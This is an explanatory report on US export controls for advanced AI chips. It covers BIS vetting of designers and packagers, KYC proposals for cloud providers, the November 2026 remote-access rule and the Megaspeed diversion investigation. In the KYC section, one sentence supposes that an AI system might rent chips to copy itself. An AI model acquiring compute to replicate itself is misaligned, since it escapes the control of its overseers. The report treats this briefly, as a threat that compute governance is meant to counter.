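Another BIS rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, changed how officials review applications to sell certain advanced chips to China. The exporter must certify, among other things, that an independent third party in the United States has tested the product's performance, so BIS does not rely on the supplier's word (Federal Register, 2026). The exporter must also certify that US supply is sufficient, that the order will not take foundry capacity away from US customers, and that the recipient has adequate security.

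According to the law firm Pillsbury, the laboratory must have relevant qualifications and meet conflict-of-interest requirements, and no company with headquarters in Macau or an embargoed country may control it. The laboratory can choose a representative sample from each batch instead of testing every chip.

Sampling works well for catching a designer that has understated its chip's speed, because every chip in the batch will be too fast and a single honest test could reveal it. It works less well for finding a few faster chips hidden among slower ones. If one chip in 100 is faster and the laboratory tests 50 at random, it has about a 61% chance of missing them all (0.99^50). A chip that its maker has slowed down with software might also pass the test and become faster later.

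| | Foundry rule | January 2026 rule on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the chip | The designer, foundry or packager | A laboratory independent of the exporter |
| Basis | The designer's statement, or a count of transistors | Measured performance |
| Who checks the voucher | BIS, when it approves the firm | BIS sets conditions on ownership, qualifications and conflicts |
| Where it applies | Advanced logic chips from foundries and packagers | Certain chips for China |

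Testing gives better evidence of a chip's speed, but a laboratory can test only a finished chip. In the Sophgo case, the foundry needed to know what it was making before it shipped the dies. Testing is also easier to require for a limited trade. The January 2026 rule caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at 50% of the amount shipped for use in the United States, whereas the foundry rule applies to ordinary processors worldwide. BIS could combine the two methods, for example by having a laboratory test samples from designers that are authorised but not yet approved.

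Neither method shows where a chip goes after the first buyer receives it.

### Industry's objections and BIS's reasons

Chip companies had asked for part of this scheme. According to BIS, public commenters on its earlier rules often asked for more detailed guidance on how to confirm that a chip was below the performance thresholds. The transistor limits gave foundries a definite test to apply, and foundries could use the lists to see which customers and packagers' word they could trust.

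BIS estimated that the January 2025 rule would add 375 licence applications a year. To limit the burden on companies, it promised that a company whose request for a listing failed would not face a new licence requirement as a result and could apply again. That promise has offered less protection since November 2026, because an unapproved designer outside the partner countries now needs a licence for its data centre chips anyway.

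The burden can also fall on firms that BIS has already approved, as in South Korea. Six of the 24 packagers on the first list were Korean, including Samsung, which also runs a foundry. As 이 explains, Korean chipmakers had used the approved-packager route as a fast track for orders from designers in third countries, and the November rule sharply limited that route. The industry fears losing business. A Malaysian designer that used to rely on a Korean packager's attestation must now get approval itself or wait for a licence, however reliable the packager is.

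Unlisted designers may also lose access to foundries that could legally serve them. A foundry with more orders than it can fill gains little from a small customer that requires a KYC form and quarterly reports and carries some risk of a penalty. Some banks close the accounts of money transfer businesses for the same reason. Nvidia and the other firms on the first list do not have this problem, so the scheme probably favors established designers over new ones, although nobody has published a measure of this effect.

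Holland & Knight expects a significant new compliance burden for designers, foundries and packagers. Morrison Foerster says some of the November changes surprised the industry, and suggests that companies consider raising their concerns with BIS, which is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Foundries have nonetheless had to comply since 19 November, because BIS issued the changes as an interim final rule.

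## Cloud and data centre operators as vetted suppliers of training compute

BIS's lists of approved designers and packagers cover companies that handle a chip before anyone uses it. Once the chip is in a data centre, the operator is the only supplier still in regular contact with the user. It bills for every hour and can stop the service at any time. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes this ability to cut off customers as a major advantage of regulating rented computing power. By contrast, a government cannot recall a chip after export or control how the owner uses it.

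### KYC checks for compute providers

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require compute providers, mostly cloud companies, to check their customers much as banks do. The duties would start at a threshold of total compute. They suggested the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of the time. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold. By one estimate, training GPT-4 cost $50 million, so firms working at that scale could afford the paperwork. The government would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it if better algorithms achieved the same results with less compute, or raise it if society became better at handling the risks.

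Above the threshold, the provider would have to:

- identify the customer, its directors and its owners, and check the details against government registers
- ask what the computing power is for and whether the customer will sublet any of it
- watch for use that does not fit the stated purpose
- report customers that match a "high-risk" profile set by the government
- keep records of the compute it supplied or refused

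Signs of high risk would include unclear funding, close ties to a country of concern, and a request for far more compute than leading models need. The government could order a provider to pause or end service to a customer that broke the rules.

A customer's compute use builds up gradually, so the provider has to keep a running total. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and a customer rents 4,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, the chips perform about 1.4 × 10^23 operations a day. Egan and Heim proposed warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, which this customer would reach after 36 and 58 days. It would reach the threshold itself after 72 days, and the provider would have to cut off its access if the checks were still incomplete. In practice the provider would usually know about the customer's plans much earlier, because an order for thousands of chips goes through its sales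 staff.

Customers could try to stay below the threshold by splitting a project among several accounts or providers, as bank customers split cash deposits to avoid triggering reports. A provider can check whether one company is behind several of its own accounts, but it cannot see its competitors' accounts. Egan and Heim therefore wanted providers to share information, perhaps with a cryptographic method that reveals only the customers two firms have in common. They warned that US antitrust law might restrict such sharing.

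An AI system might try to rent chips to copy itself, a kind of customer that banks did not have to consider when their rules were written. A cloud provider that deals only with legal entities would make this harder.

### What billing and usage data can show

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that compute providers secure AI systems and infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do and act against those who break the rules. The paper argued that providers already have most of the non-confidential information they need to work out how much compute a job has used and whether it is, for example, large-scale training or inference (running a finished model).

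The amount of compute is easier to establish. Providers charge by the chip-hour, so they know how many chips a customer had and for how long. But the bill does not show how close to peak speed the chips ran. If 4,000 H100s run for 60 days, they perform about 6 × 10^24 operations at 30% of peak speed and just over 10^25 at 50%, so customers with the same bill could fall on either side of the EU's 10^25 threshold.

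A provider can start to tell training from inference by looking at how the customer wants the chips connected. Training a large model usually spreads one job over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so the customer needs a fast network between them. Inference can run on many small groups of chips that hardly communicate, and demand for it tends to rise and fall with the times of day people use the model. These are only tendencies, and some training methods look much like inference while they run, because the model generates huge numbers of answers and learns from them. Egan and Heim accepted that a provider cannot always tell what its chips are doing, and left the analysis of network traffic to later research.

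Providers could learn more by looking at the customer's code and data, but contracts generally forbid this, and some providers sell "confidential computing" services that make it technically impossible. A provider therefore cannot normally know what data a model learned from, how it works or whether it can do anything dangerous. It also cannot easily verify what the customer says about its plans.

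A threshold also misses dangerous models that need little compute. Egan and Heim cited existing smaller models that raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons, and left those to other safeguards. A threshold low enough to catch them would give the government too many reports about harmless work, a problem that banks have already created for financial investigators.

### The 2024 proposal and the validated operators of 2025

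When Egan and Heim wrote, US cloud companies had no duty to verify customers before giving them access to advanced AI chips. In January 2021, President Trump had ordered the Commerce Department to require identity checks on cloud customers to counter cyberattacks. Three years later, the department proposed a rule that would have made US cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks.

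The rule was still a proposal in January 2025, when President Trump revoked a 2023 order by President Biden that supported the reporting duty. Trump's 2021 order supports the identity checks, so they could survive, but their status since January 2025 is unclear.

BIS meanwhile tried approving operators in advance. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule, exempted trusted buyers from its worldwide licence requirement. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes two kinds of "validated end user" among data centre operators:

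| | Universal validated end user | National validated end user |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Companies from the US and certain allied and partner countries | Companies with headquarters anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries |
| What approval allowed | Building data centres almost anywhere without further authorisation | Building in specified places, up to a specified size |
| Limits on placement | At least 75% of controlled chips in the US and allied countries, and at most 7% in any one other country | An allocation for each country |

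For example, an operator with universal status and 100,000 controlled chips would have had to keep 75,000 of them in the US and allied countries. It could have put the other 25,000 elsewhere, but only if it spread them over at least four countries. These limits would have kept most of the computing power within reach of the US and allied governments even if BIS had misjudged the operator.

BIS divided the scheme in two partly because one data centre may involve several companies. One may own the building, another the chips, and others may guard the site, run the computer security or use the computing power. Checking only the owner could therefore miss another company that needs vetting.

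BIS never enforced the framework, so its placement limits were never tested in practice. Dropping the framework also removed its presumption that some cloud services for Chinese AI developers would lead to an illegal export of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. According to Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025), formal withdrawal would leave no US export control on renting out chips.

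In the meantime, BIS issued a policy statement that treated training models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible military-intelligence or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). A foreign company that did such training could end up on the US trade blacklist if the model could support those uses.

The November 2026 rule formally removed the validated status for data centres, although BIS kept its general programme for validated buyers. A similar arrangement remains in the United Arab Emirates. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) announced in July that the country's government and certain companies could receive advanced chips there without a licence. Holland & Knight reports that the November rule preserves an exception for preapproved entities.

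### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best US chips, so some rented them. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reports that in July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that the Chinese lab Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that remote access supplied about a fifth of China's AI computing power in November 2026. The Institute for Progress forecast a quarter by the end of the year.

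Under the new rule, anyone who ships advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP. "Restricted companies" here means companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Knowledge" includes being aware that such access is highly probable, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by choosing not to look into obvious signs.

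BIS has no list of approved operators under this rule. It relies on the sellers of chips and servers to question them. A seller has four things to do:

1. It obtains information about the data centre's own KYC checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer.
2. It works out how much computing power restricted companies can use. Capacity at "linked" data centres counts together, meaning sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole", even if the only link is digital.
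3. If the total is too high, it applies for a licence. If the data centre refuses to answer or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.
4. If it ships without a licence, it tells the recipient in writing that a later change to a restricted use will need BIS's authorisation.

The ownership question is wider than the test for a licence, which depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. National Law Review explains that BIS wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs.

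The rule also covers indirect access, such as when a customer in Japan uses the data centre to train a model for a Chinese company, or even supplies a Chinese company with models. An operator that knows its direct customers well may still not know who receives their models. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends contracts that forbid restricted use and resale and give the operator rights to audit, suspend or terminate. Egan and Heim had wanted the government to be able to order a suspension.

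American operators get only partial relief from licensing. Shipments to a US company's data centre in Malaysia need no country licence, as long as the supplier reports monthly to BIS. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the remote access rule has no exception for US-owned data centres. The same company would need authorisation before renting more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer.

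The main exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for shops and social media. A system that generates text, images or software doesn't qualify. Customers may use the computing power only for recommender systems, and the supplier must tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it gets and what checks the supplier made. Katten points out that BIS contradicts this exemption in its introduction to the rule, where it says that operators serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.

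Other data centres already serving restricted companies also had until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. BIS reviews each application individually, and it expects about a hundred more a year, according to ChinaTalk. Data centres must apply if they provide a "significant volume" of computing power, a term the rule does not define. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says that anything above 12 million TPP probably counts.

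BIS has also reinterpreted an older control. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere "for" a company based in a restricted country. BIS now says this rule has always covered data centres where such a company uses more than half the computing power, and it urges exporters that broke the rule to report themselves. Two settlements BIS announced in 2026 suggest how much self-reporting may reduce a penalty. Bosch, which had reported its own unlicensed shipments to Huawei, agreed to a penalty of half their value. Applied Materials paid twice the value of its illegal shipments to China, the most the law allows.

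The 50% test is far looser than the new limit. Earlier in November, Nvidia told data centre operators that 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. An operator with 100,000 H100s could have complied while renting 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 65 times what it may now provide without a licence.

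### How much training 12 million TPP allows

TPP measures speed, so the limit applies to the computing power available at any moment. To compare it with a training threshold, one has to add time. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

So 757 chips stay below the limit and 758 exceed it. At 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, 758 chips perform:

758 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 3.03 × 10^17 FLOP per second

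Reaching the EU threshold would take:

10^25 ÷ (3.03 × 10^17) = 3.3 × 10^7 seconds, or about 382 days

Training a model with ten times as much compute, 10^26 FLOP, would take about ten and a half years. The January 2025 framework controlled the weights of certain models trained with more compute than that, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025).

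These times hold only if the customer does nothing else with the chips. Egan and Heim note that developers run experiments and revise their plans, so they may use two to four times the compute of the final training run. A developer that did all this work within the limit would need about two to four years for a model of 10^25 FLOP.

Faster chips do not give the customer more computing power under the limit, because each one counts for more TPP. By National Law Review's calculation, five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, with 72 processors each, are enough to exceed 12 million TPP. Lower precision does help, because TPP multiplies speed by bit length. A customer who trains with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones can perform twice as many operations within the same TPP, so training would take about six months instead of a year if the chips run as efficiently.

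WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The January 2025 framework would have let a single customer receive 26.9 million TPP of chips each year without an individual licence, more than twice the threshold. Still, 757 H100s are enough to adapt an existing model or serve a finished one to many users, and BIS would not have reviewed either use.

### When customers pool their access

Several restricted companies could each rent just under 12 million TPP and train one model together:

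| Companies, each with 757 H100s | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 382 days | 10.5 years |
| 5 | 76 days | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 38 days | 382 days |

Lawyers describe the limit in different ways. National Law Review (2026), in a separate guide to the rule, refers to access "to or for a company", which suggests that each customer has a separate allowance and that an operator could serve all ten without a licence. WilmerHale instead adds up the access that all restricted companies receive at a data centre and any linked sites, so the second company would take the operator over the limit. A careful operator will probably use the stricter count until BIS explains which is right.

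Even if each company has its own allowance, ten companies cannot safely rent compute on behalf of one. The access would be "for" that one company, so an operator that knew about the arrangement would need authorisation. BIS would have difficulty detecting the arrangement, especially if the companies rented from ten different operators, each of which would see only one customer just below the limit.

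Training across separate sites is harder because the chips have to exchange results over slower connections. If the companies built a network good enough to run one job across all the sites, the sites might count as "linked data centres", which would make the total subject to the rule after all. But each operator would see only its own part of the network. Sharing customer information, as Egan and Heim proposed, would be the most likely way to detect the link.

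Pooling could not easily replace the compute Chinese labs have now. ChinaTalk estimates that the rented clusters they can use for their most advanced models are equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. Replacing that in lots of 757 would take nearly 1,600 separate arrangements. A few dozen might go unnoticed, but that many would be hard to hide from even a modest investigation.

### Customer privacy

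AI developers guard their code and data closely and would object to a cloud company inspecting them. Egan and Heim feared that intrusive rules would send customers to providers in less regulated countries. But they said their scheme needs only company details, which customers already give their banks, and figures that providers collect for billing.

A cloud provider's billing and network data are convincing evidence of how much compute a customer uses, but weaker evidence of what it is for. If the data leave doubt, the provider must ask the customer and cannot easily check the reply. Egan and Heim hoped that technical methods would eventually let customers prove facts about a training run without revealing anything else.

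The November rule raises a different privacy problem, because BIS now expects a data centre to give information about its customer checks to whoever sells it chips. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, information about customers would go mainly to the government. A chip seller may also run a cloud business or invest in one, so a data centre operator might reasonably hesitate to reveal its largest customers. But if the operator refuses, the seller cannot safely ship the chips.

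Moving to another country's cloud is also a less effective way to avoid the rule than it was in 2023. The rule applies to US-controlled chips wherever they are, so a customer would have to find other chips as well as another provider.

### Legal authority

For many years BIS said it did not regulate cloud computing. In 2009 it advised that providing computing power was not subject to export controls, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. It repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The researcher Ryan Fedasiuk told Hindustan Times (*US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*) that the Commerce Department had considered controlling computing power as early as the mid-2000s, but its lawyers concluded that it lacked the authority.

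BIS itself supported a bill to provide that authority, the Remote Access Security Act. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. In June, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, gave opponents of the rule an argument by writing that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreign adversaries use controlled chips remotely.

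The best defence of the rule is that much of it still concerns goods. A server maker that ships chips to a data centre is exporting them, and BIS has long required licences for exports for particular uses. This defence is weaker for chips already installed. If an operator in Norway signs a Chinese customer in 2027, no chip moves, yet BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country. WilmerHale adds that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition makes the 90-day licences necessary. A court might therefore uphold the control on new shipments and reject the one on existing data centres.

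BIS's claim about the 50% test is also open to challenge. In October 2023, BIS said it was still considering how to respond to its concern that China might use cloud services to undermine the controls. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* took this to mean that the chip controls in force did not cover such services. An operator that relied on the 2009 advice could reasonably complain if BIS now penalised it.

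Many operators may comply whatever the courts decide. BIS has threatened future export restrictions on data centres that keep operating without a licence, and an operator that cannot buy new chips will soon lose customers to one that can. The threat works only if operators expect BIS to carry it out. ChinaTalk considers the rule a strong tool but doubts whether the Commerce Department will use it.

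### Data centres and customers in the United States

The rule does not cover data centres in the US, because chips installed there have never been exported. Under this rule, a Chinese company needs BIS's approval to rent 758 H100s in Malaysia but not in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the point.

The gap may be less serious than it looks, since US authorities can inspect a data centre and demand its records much more easily in Virginia than in Malaysia. But they first have to know that a customer is worth investigating. The identity checks that Commerce proposed in 2024 would have helped with this, and the Remote Access Security Act might let BIS require licences for such customers too.

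An American-owned customer comes under the rule only if it helps to train models for restricted companies or supplies models to those companies. Otherwise it can use 10^26 FLOP to train a model in a foreign data centre, and the rule does not require the operator to ask about the customer's safety practices. Egan and Heim's broader scheme would have identified every customer above the threshold and let the government make access depend on safety and security standards. BIS designed the November rule to keep computing power from particular countries, so it gives the public no assurance about how American companies train their models.

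### Developers that own their data centres

Provider checks depend on the provider and the customer being different companies. When Google trains a model in its own data centre, there is no outside supplier to ask questions or refuse service. This exception is large because Google and four other companies own most of the world's AI compute, though they rent much of it to others.

Export controls already bar restricted companies from avoiding the rental limit by buying their own servers without a licence. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence to receive advanced chips even at a site abroad, such as a data centre in Thailand. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of helping to divert Nvidia chips, shows why sellers also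 have to find out who really controls a buyer.

For American developers, Egan and Heim suggested that large technology companies monitor their own computing and keep the same records as a cloud provider. They thought this would probably need a new presidential order. An inspector could examine these records, but the company would be reporting on itself, and nobody outside it could stop a training run by cutting off the service.

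## Megaspeed: chips sold through a vendor's own partner scheme

Nvidia runs a scheme for "cloud partners", through which it vets some of the companies that rent out its chips. One of these partners, the Singapore company Megaspeed, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed sent chips to China. They announced no charges when they described the investigation in November 2026.

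Reports about the case often mix up three things, though proof of one would not prove the others. Megaspeed rented computing power to Chinese companies, which US rules generally allowed at the time. US officials suspect that it also shipped chips to China, which would have been illegal without a licence. Unnamed officials also suspect its former head, Alice Huang, of working for Chinese intelligence.

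### How Nvidia approves cloud partners

Nvidia often does not sell directly to the company that runs its chips, because server makers and resellers come between them, as Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) describes. The partner scheme gives Nvidia a relationship with operators that may have bought their servers from someone else.

Nvidia told the Wall Street Journal that its compliance team evaluates partners before they receive its products, according to PC Gamer's *The WSJ says it's tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips ended up*. The reported statement doesn't include what would lead Nvidia to refuse a partner.

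Bloomberg reported that Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of the company's creation in 2023 (The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*). Four days is long enough to search company registers and sanctions lists, but probably not to inspect data centres that a new operator has yet to build. Nvidia may have started its checks earlier. The Financial Times reported that Megaspeed used its relationship with the Chinese technology company Alibaba to win partner status, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. This Chinese connection later worried US officials.

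Partner status does not replace an export licence. Its value is mainly commercial, because customers and lenders may take it as a sign that Nvidia has checked the company. Megaspeed advertised its status on its website.

Nvidia's checks were especially important in Malaysia, where Megaspeed did much of its business. Before November 2026, US rules did not generally require a licence to ship advanced chips there, and Malaysia required no import permit. A former US Commerce Department official told the Wall Street Journal that the government was leaving companies to do their own due diligence.

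### From games company to major chip buyer

Megaspeed began in 2015 as the Singapore arm of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company. Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that state investors backed 7Road. In March 2023 the company changed its name to Megaspeed, and its ownership passed to Huang Le Limited, which bears Alice Huang's Chinese name. Another new company, Swiftdata, became Megaspeed's sole owner that November, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

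Company records list Alice Huang as a director only from March to November 2023. But US officials interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left that August. A seller that relied on the register of directors would have missed the person running the company.

Nvidia said in 2025 that Megaspeed's owner and operator was headquartered outside China and had no Chinese shareholders, according to Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*. Reuters has since described Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, as the controlling shareholder, according to UA.News' *US adds chip company Megaspeed to trade blacklist*.

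The New York Times investigation *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* found that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had quickly acquired nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products, mostly through the US branch of a Chinese company. Bloomberg later counted at least $4.6 billion of Megaspeed imports by November 2025, containing about 136,000 chips, according to Thairath Online. The chips went to Malaysia and Indonesia.

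### Renting computing power to Chinese customers

Alibaba was one of Megaspeed's main customers. Renting out the chips was itself generally lawful if they stayed outside China and the customer was not under sanctions or planning a forbidden use. Nvidia defended such rentals as a way to maintain US leadership in AI. The November 2026 rule on remote access has since restricted them.

The financing is harder to judge because US rules already restricted shipping chips abroad "for" a Chinese company. In June 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged equipment and other assets to Apex, an Alibaba company in Singapore, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*. Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity, a person familiar with the deal told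 Reuters.

According to Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others*, internal Megaspeed records that Reuters reviewed include a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, or about $3.4 million per system. In the sale that the Wall Street Journal traced, an Indonesian company paid around $100 million for 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips, or about $3.1 million per rack. If Megaspeed's systems were similar racks, the deposit would have covered roughly the full price of the hardware.

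This does not make Alibaba the owner. Reuters' source said such prepayments are common between data centres and their customers, and the records do not identify who used the computing power. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips. But if a customer pays for nearly all the hardware and holds a claim on it, investigators have good reason to ask who the shipment was really for.

### The suspected shipments to China

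In September 2024 a BIS official visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia. According to the New York Times, as summarised in Tayyar's *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, US officials worried that Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes might be moved elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, though they had no conclusive evidence.

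According to the same account, US officials passed their concerns to Nvidia, Singapore and Malaysia. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs disputes part of this, saying it first learned of US interest in Megaspeed during another inspection, on 24 June 2025 (The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*).

A larger discrepancy came from Nvidia's own count. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips across Megaspeed's sites, roughly 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. Some of the missing chips may have been in storage or in transit, or may have arrived after Nvidia counted. Nvidia said it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no evidence that chips had gone to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

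In November 2026 Bloomberg found that loan documents for a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang listed restricted Nvidia hardware. One company that installed hardware there, Shanghai Shuoyao, confirmed that it was a service provider to Megaspeed. In 2024 Megaspeed had shown investors an artist's impression of the Shanghai project as its largest data centre, without naming the country. Bloomberg said it had no evidence that Megaspeed itself had sent the hardware there.

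Customs records show that another company at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia in May 2025. The paperwork described "storage chassis", but the product code was for computing servers, and the unit price of $264,108 was within the range for servers with Nvidia chips. At that price, the shipment held about 42 units. If each was a standard server with eight chips, it contained fewer than 350 chips, less than 1% of the 50,000 in question.

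Malaysia has required a permit to re-export such chips since July 2025. Its trade ministry says it never gave one to Speedmatrix, and it is working with customs to find out whether any chips left the country, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*.

### Singapore's investigation

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its police looked for offences under local law. In February 2025 the police and Singapore Customs began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies over possible false declarations about server purchases. The companies had exported servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere.

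A year later the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning, because they judged that she had given inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. The authorities said they had received little information from the United States, so the decision does not show that no wrongdoing occurred. Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

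### Nvidia's sales ban and the US blacklist

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after the Commerce Department asked for its sales records, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). But Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments for another eight months, directly from Nvidia or through other sellers. Nvidia says the Commerce Department gave permission. It is unclear whether the ban covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries.

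In November 2026, Nvidia still listed Megaspeed as a cloud partner, although it had decided 17 months earlier to stop selling to the company. Anyone who checked the list would have seen Megaspeed presented as approved.

The US government took longer to act. In August 2025 Nvidia contacted Commerce officials and asked to meet one of the investigators. The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department stopped its investigation after this contact and that the case moved to the Justice Department, according to TNW's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia stepped in, NYT reports*. BIS says it follows the rules in all its investigations. Nvidia says it talks to the Commerce Department to provide information and seek guidance, according to Denar's *Нови проблеми Nvidia*. House Democrats are looking into whether Nvidia influenced the case.

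US agencies also disagreed over whether to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted the company listed for months, but that "Commerce has the pen" (RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026)). According to the Federal Register, the committee that decides has members from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury, and can add a company by majority vote. Four members could outvote Commerce, but Bessent's remark suggests that Commerce could still delay a listing.

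The delay may have had little to do with Nvidia. Commerce had not added anyone to the list since October 2025, and Reuters reported that the administration was holding off on adding more than 100 other companies to avoid worsening relations with China.

Commerce finally listed Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on 23 November 2026. A listing requires reasonable cause to believe that a company has acted against US interests or poses a significant risk of doing so (Federal Register, 2025), so Commerce did not have to prove that Megaspeed diverted any chips.

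### The espionage allegation

The New York Times reported that US authorities believed Alice Huang was linked to Chinese intelligence and had given it information. UA.News notes that Reuters could not confirm the report. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, CNN found that US officials disagreed about the evidence, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion. China calls the allegation "groundless", and Singapore says it was not investigating her for espionage.

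Megaspeed says recent media reports include claims about its business that lack verifiable evidence, according to The Indian Express. Nvidia is investigating whether foreign intelligence targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang. He resigned on 12 November after reports of a personal relationship between them, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. Such a relationship would be a conflict of interest for a company vetting a customer, but investigators would still have to establish whether it affected any decision about Megaspeed.

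### Estimates of diverted chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved computing power equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The estimate covers only physical shipments, not computing power rented abroad.

Epoch AI estimated the same quantity in two ways, using simulations that varied the uncertain inputs. It then combined the results, giving more weight to the estimate based on diversion cases because some of those cases rest on indictments with specific quantities.

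| Approach | How it works | Median, in H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Adds up alleged cases, discounts doubtful ones and adjusts for undetected smuggling | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | Multiplies the number of sellers in China by the chips each handles, then adjusts for sales outside this market | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | Weighted average of the simulations | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

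The diversion estimate depends most on the detection rate. Epoch AI's central guess is 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, which means the real total could be anywhere from 10 times the detected amount down to 1.25 times. The central guess draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not apply to chip smuggling.

The national estimate cannot serve as evidence against Megaspeed because it is partly based on the allegations about Megaspeed. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversion cases totals about 282,000 H100 equivalents, and the 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count account for about 111,000 of that total. The model allows for anywhere from none to all of those chips to have reached China.

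*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the US think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gave a similar earlier estimate of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024. But the two estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI borrowed part of its resale method from CNAS. Trade statistics are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of the matching exports, though the statistics do not show who shipped the servers.

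### Nvidia's conflict of interest

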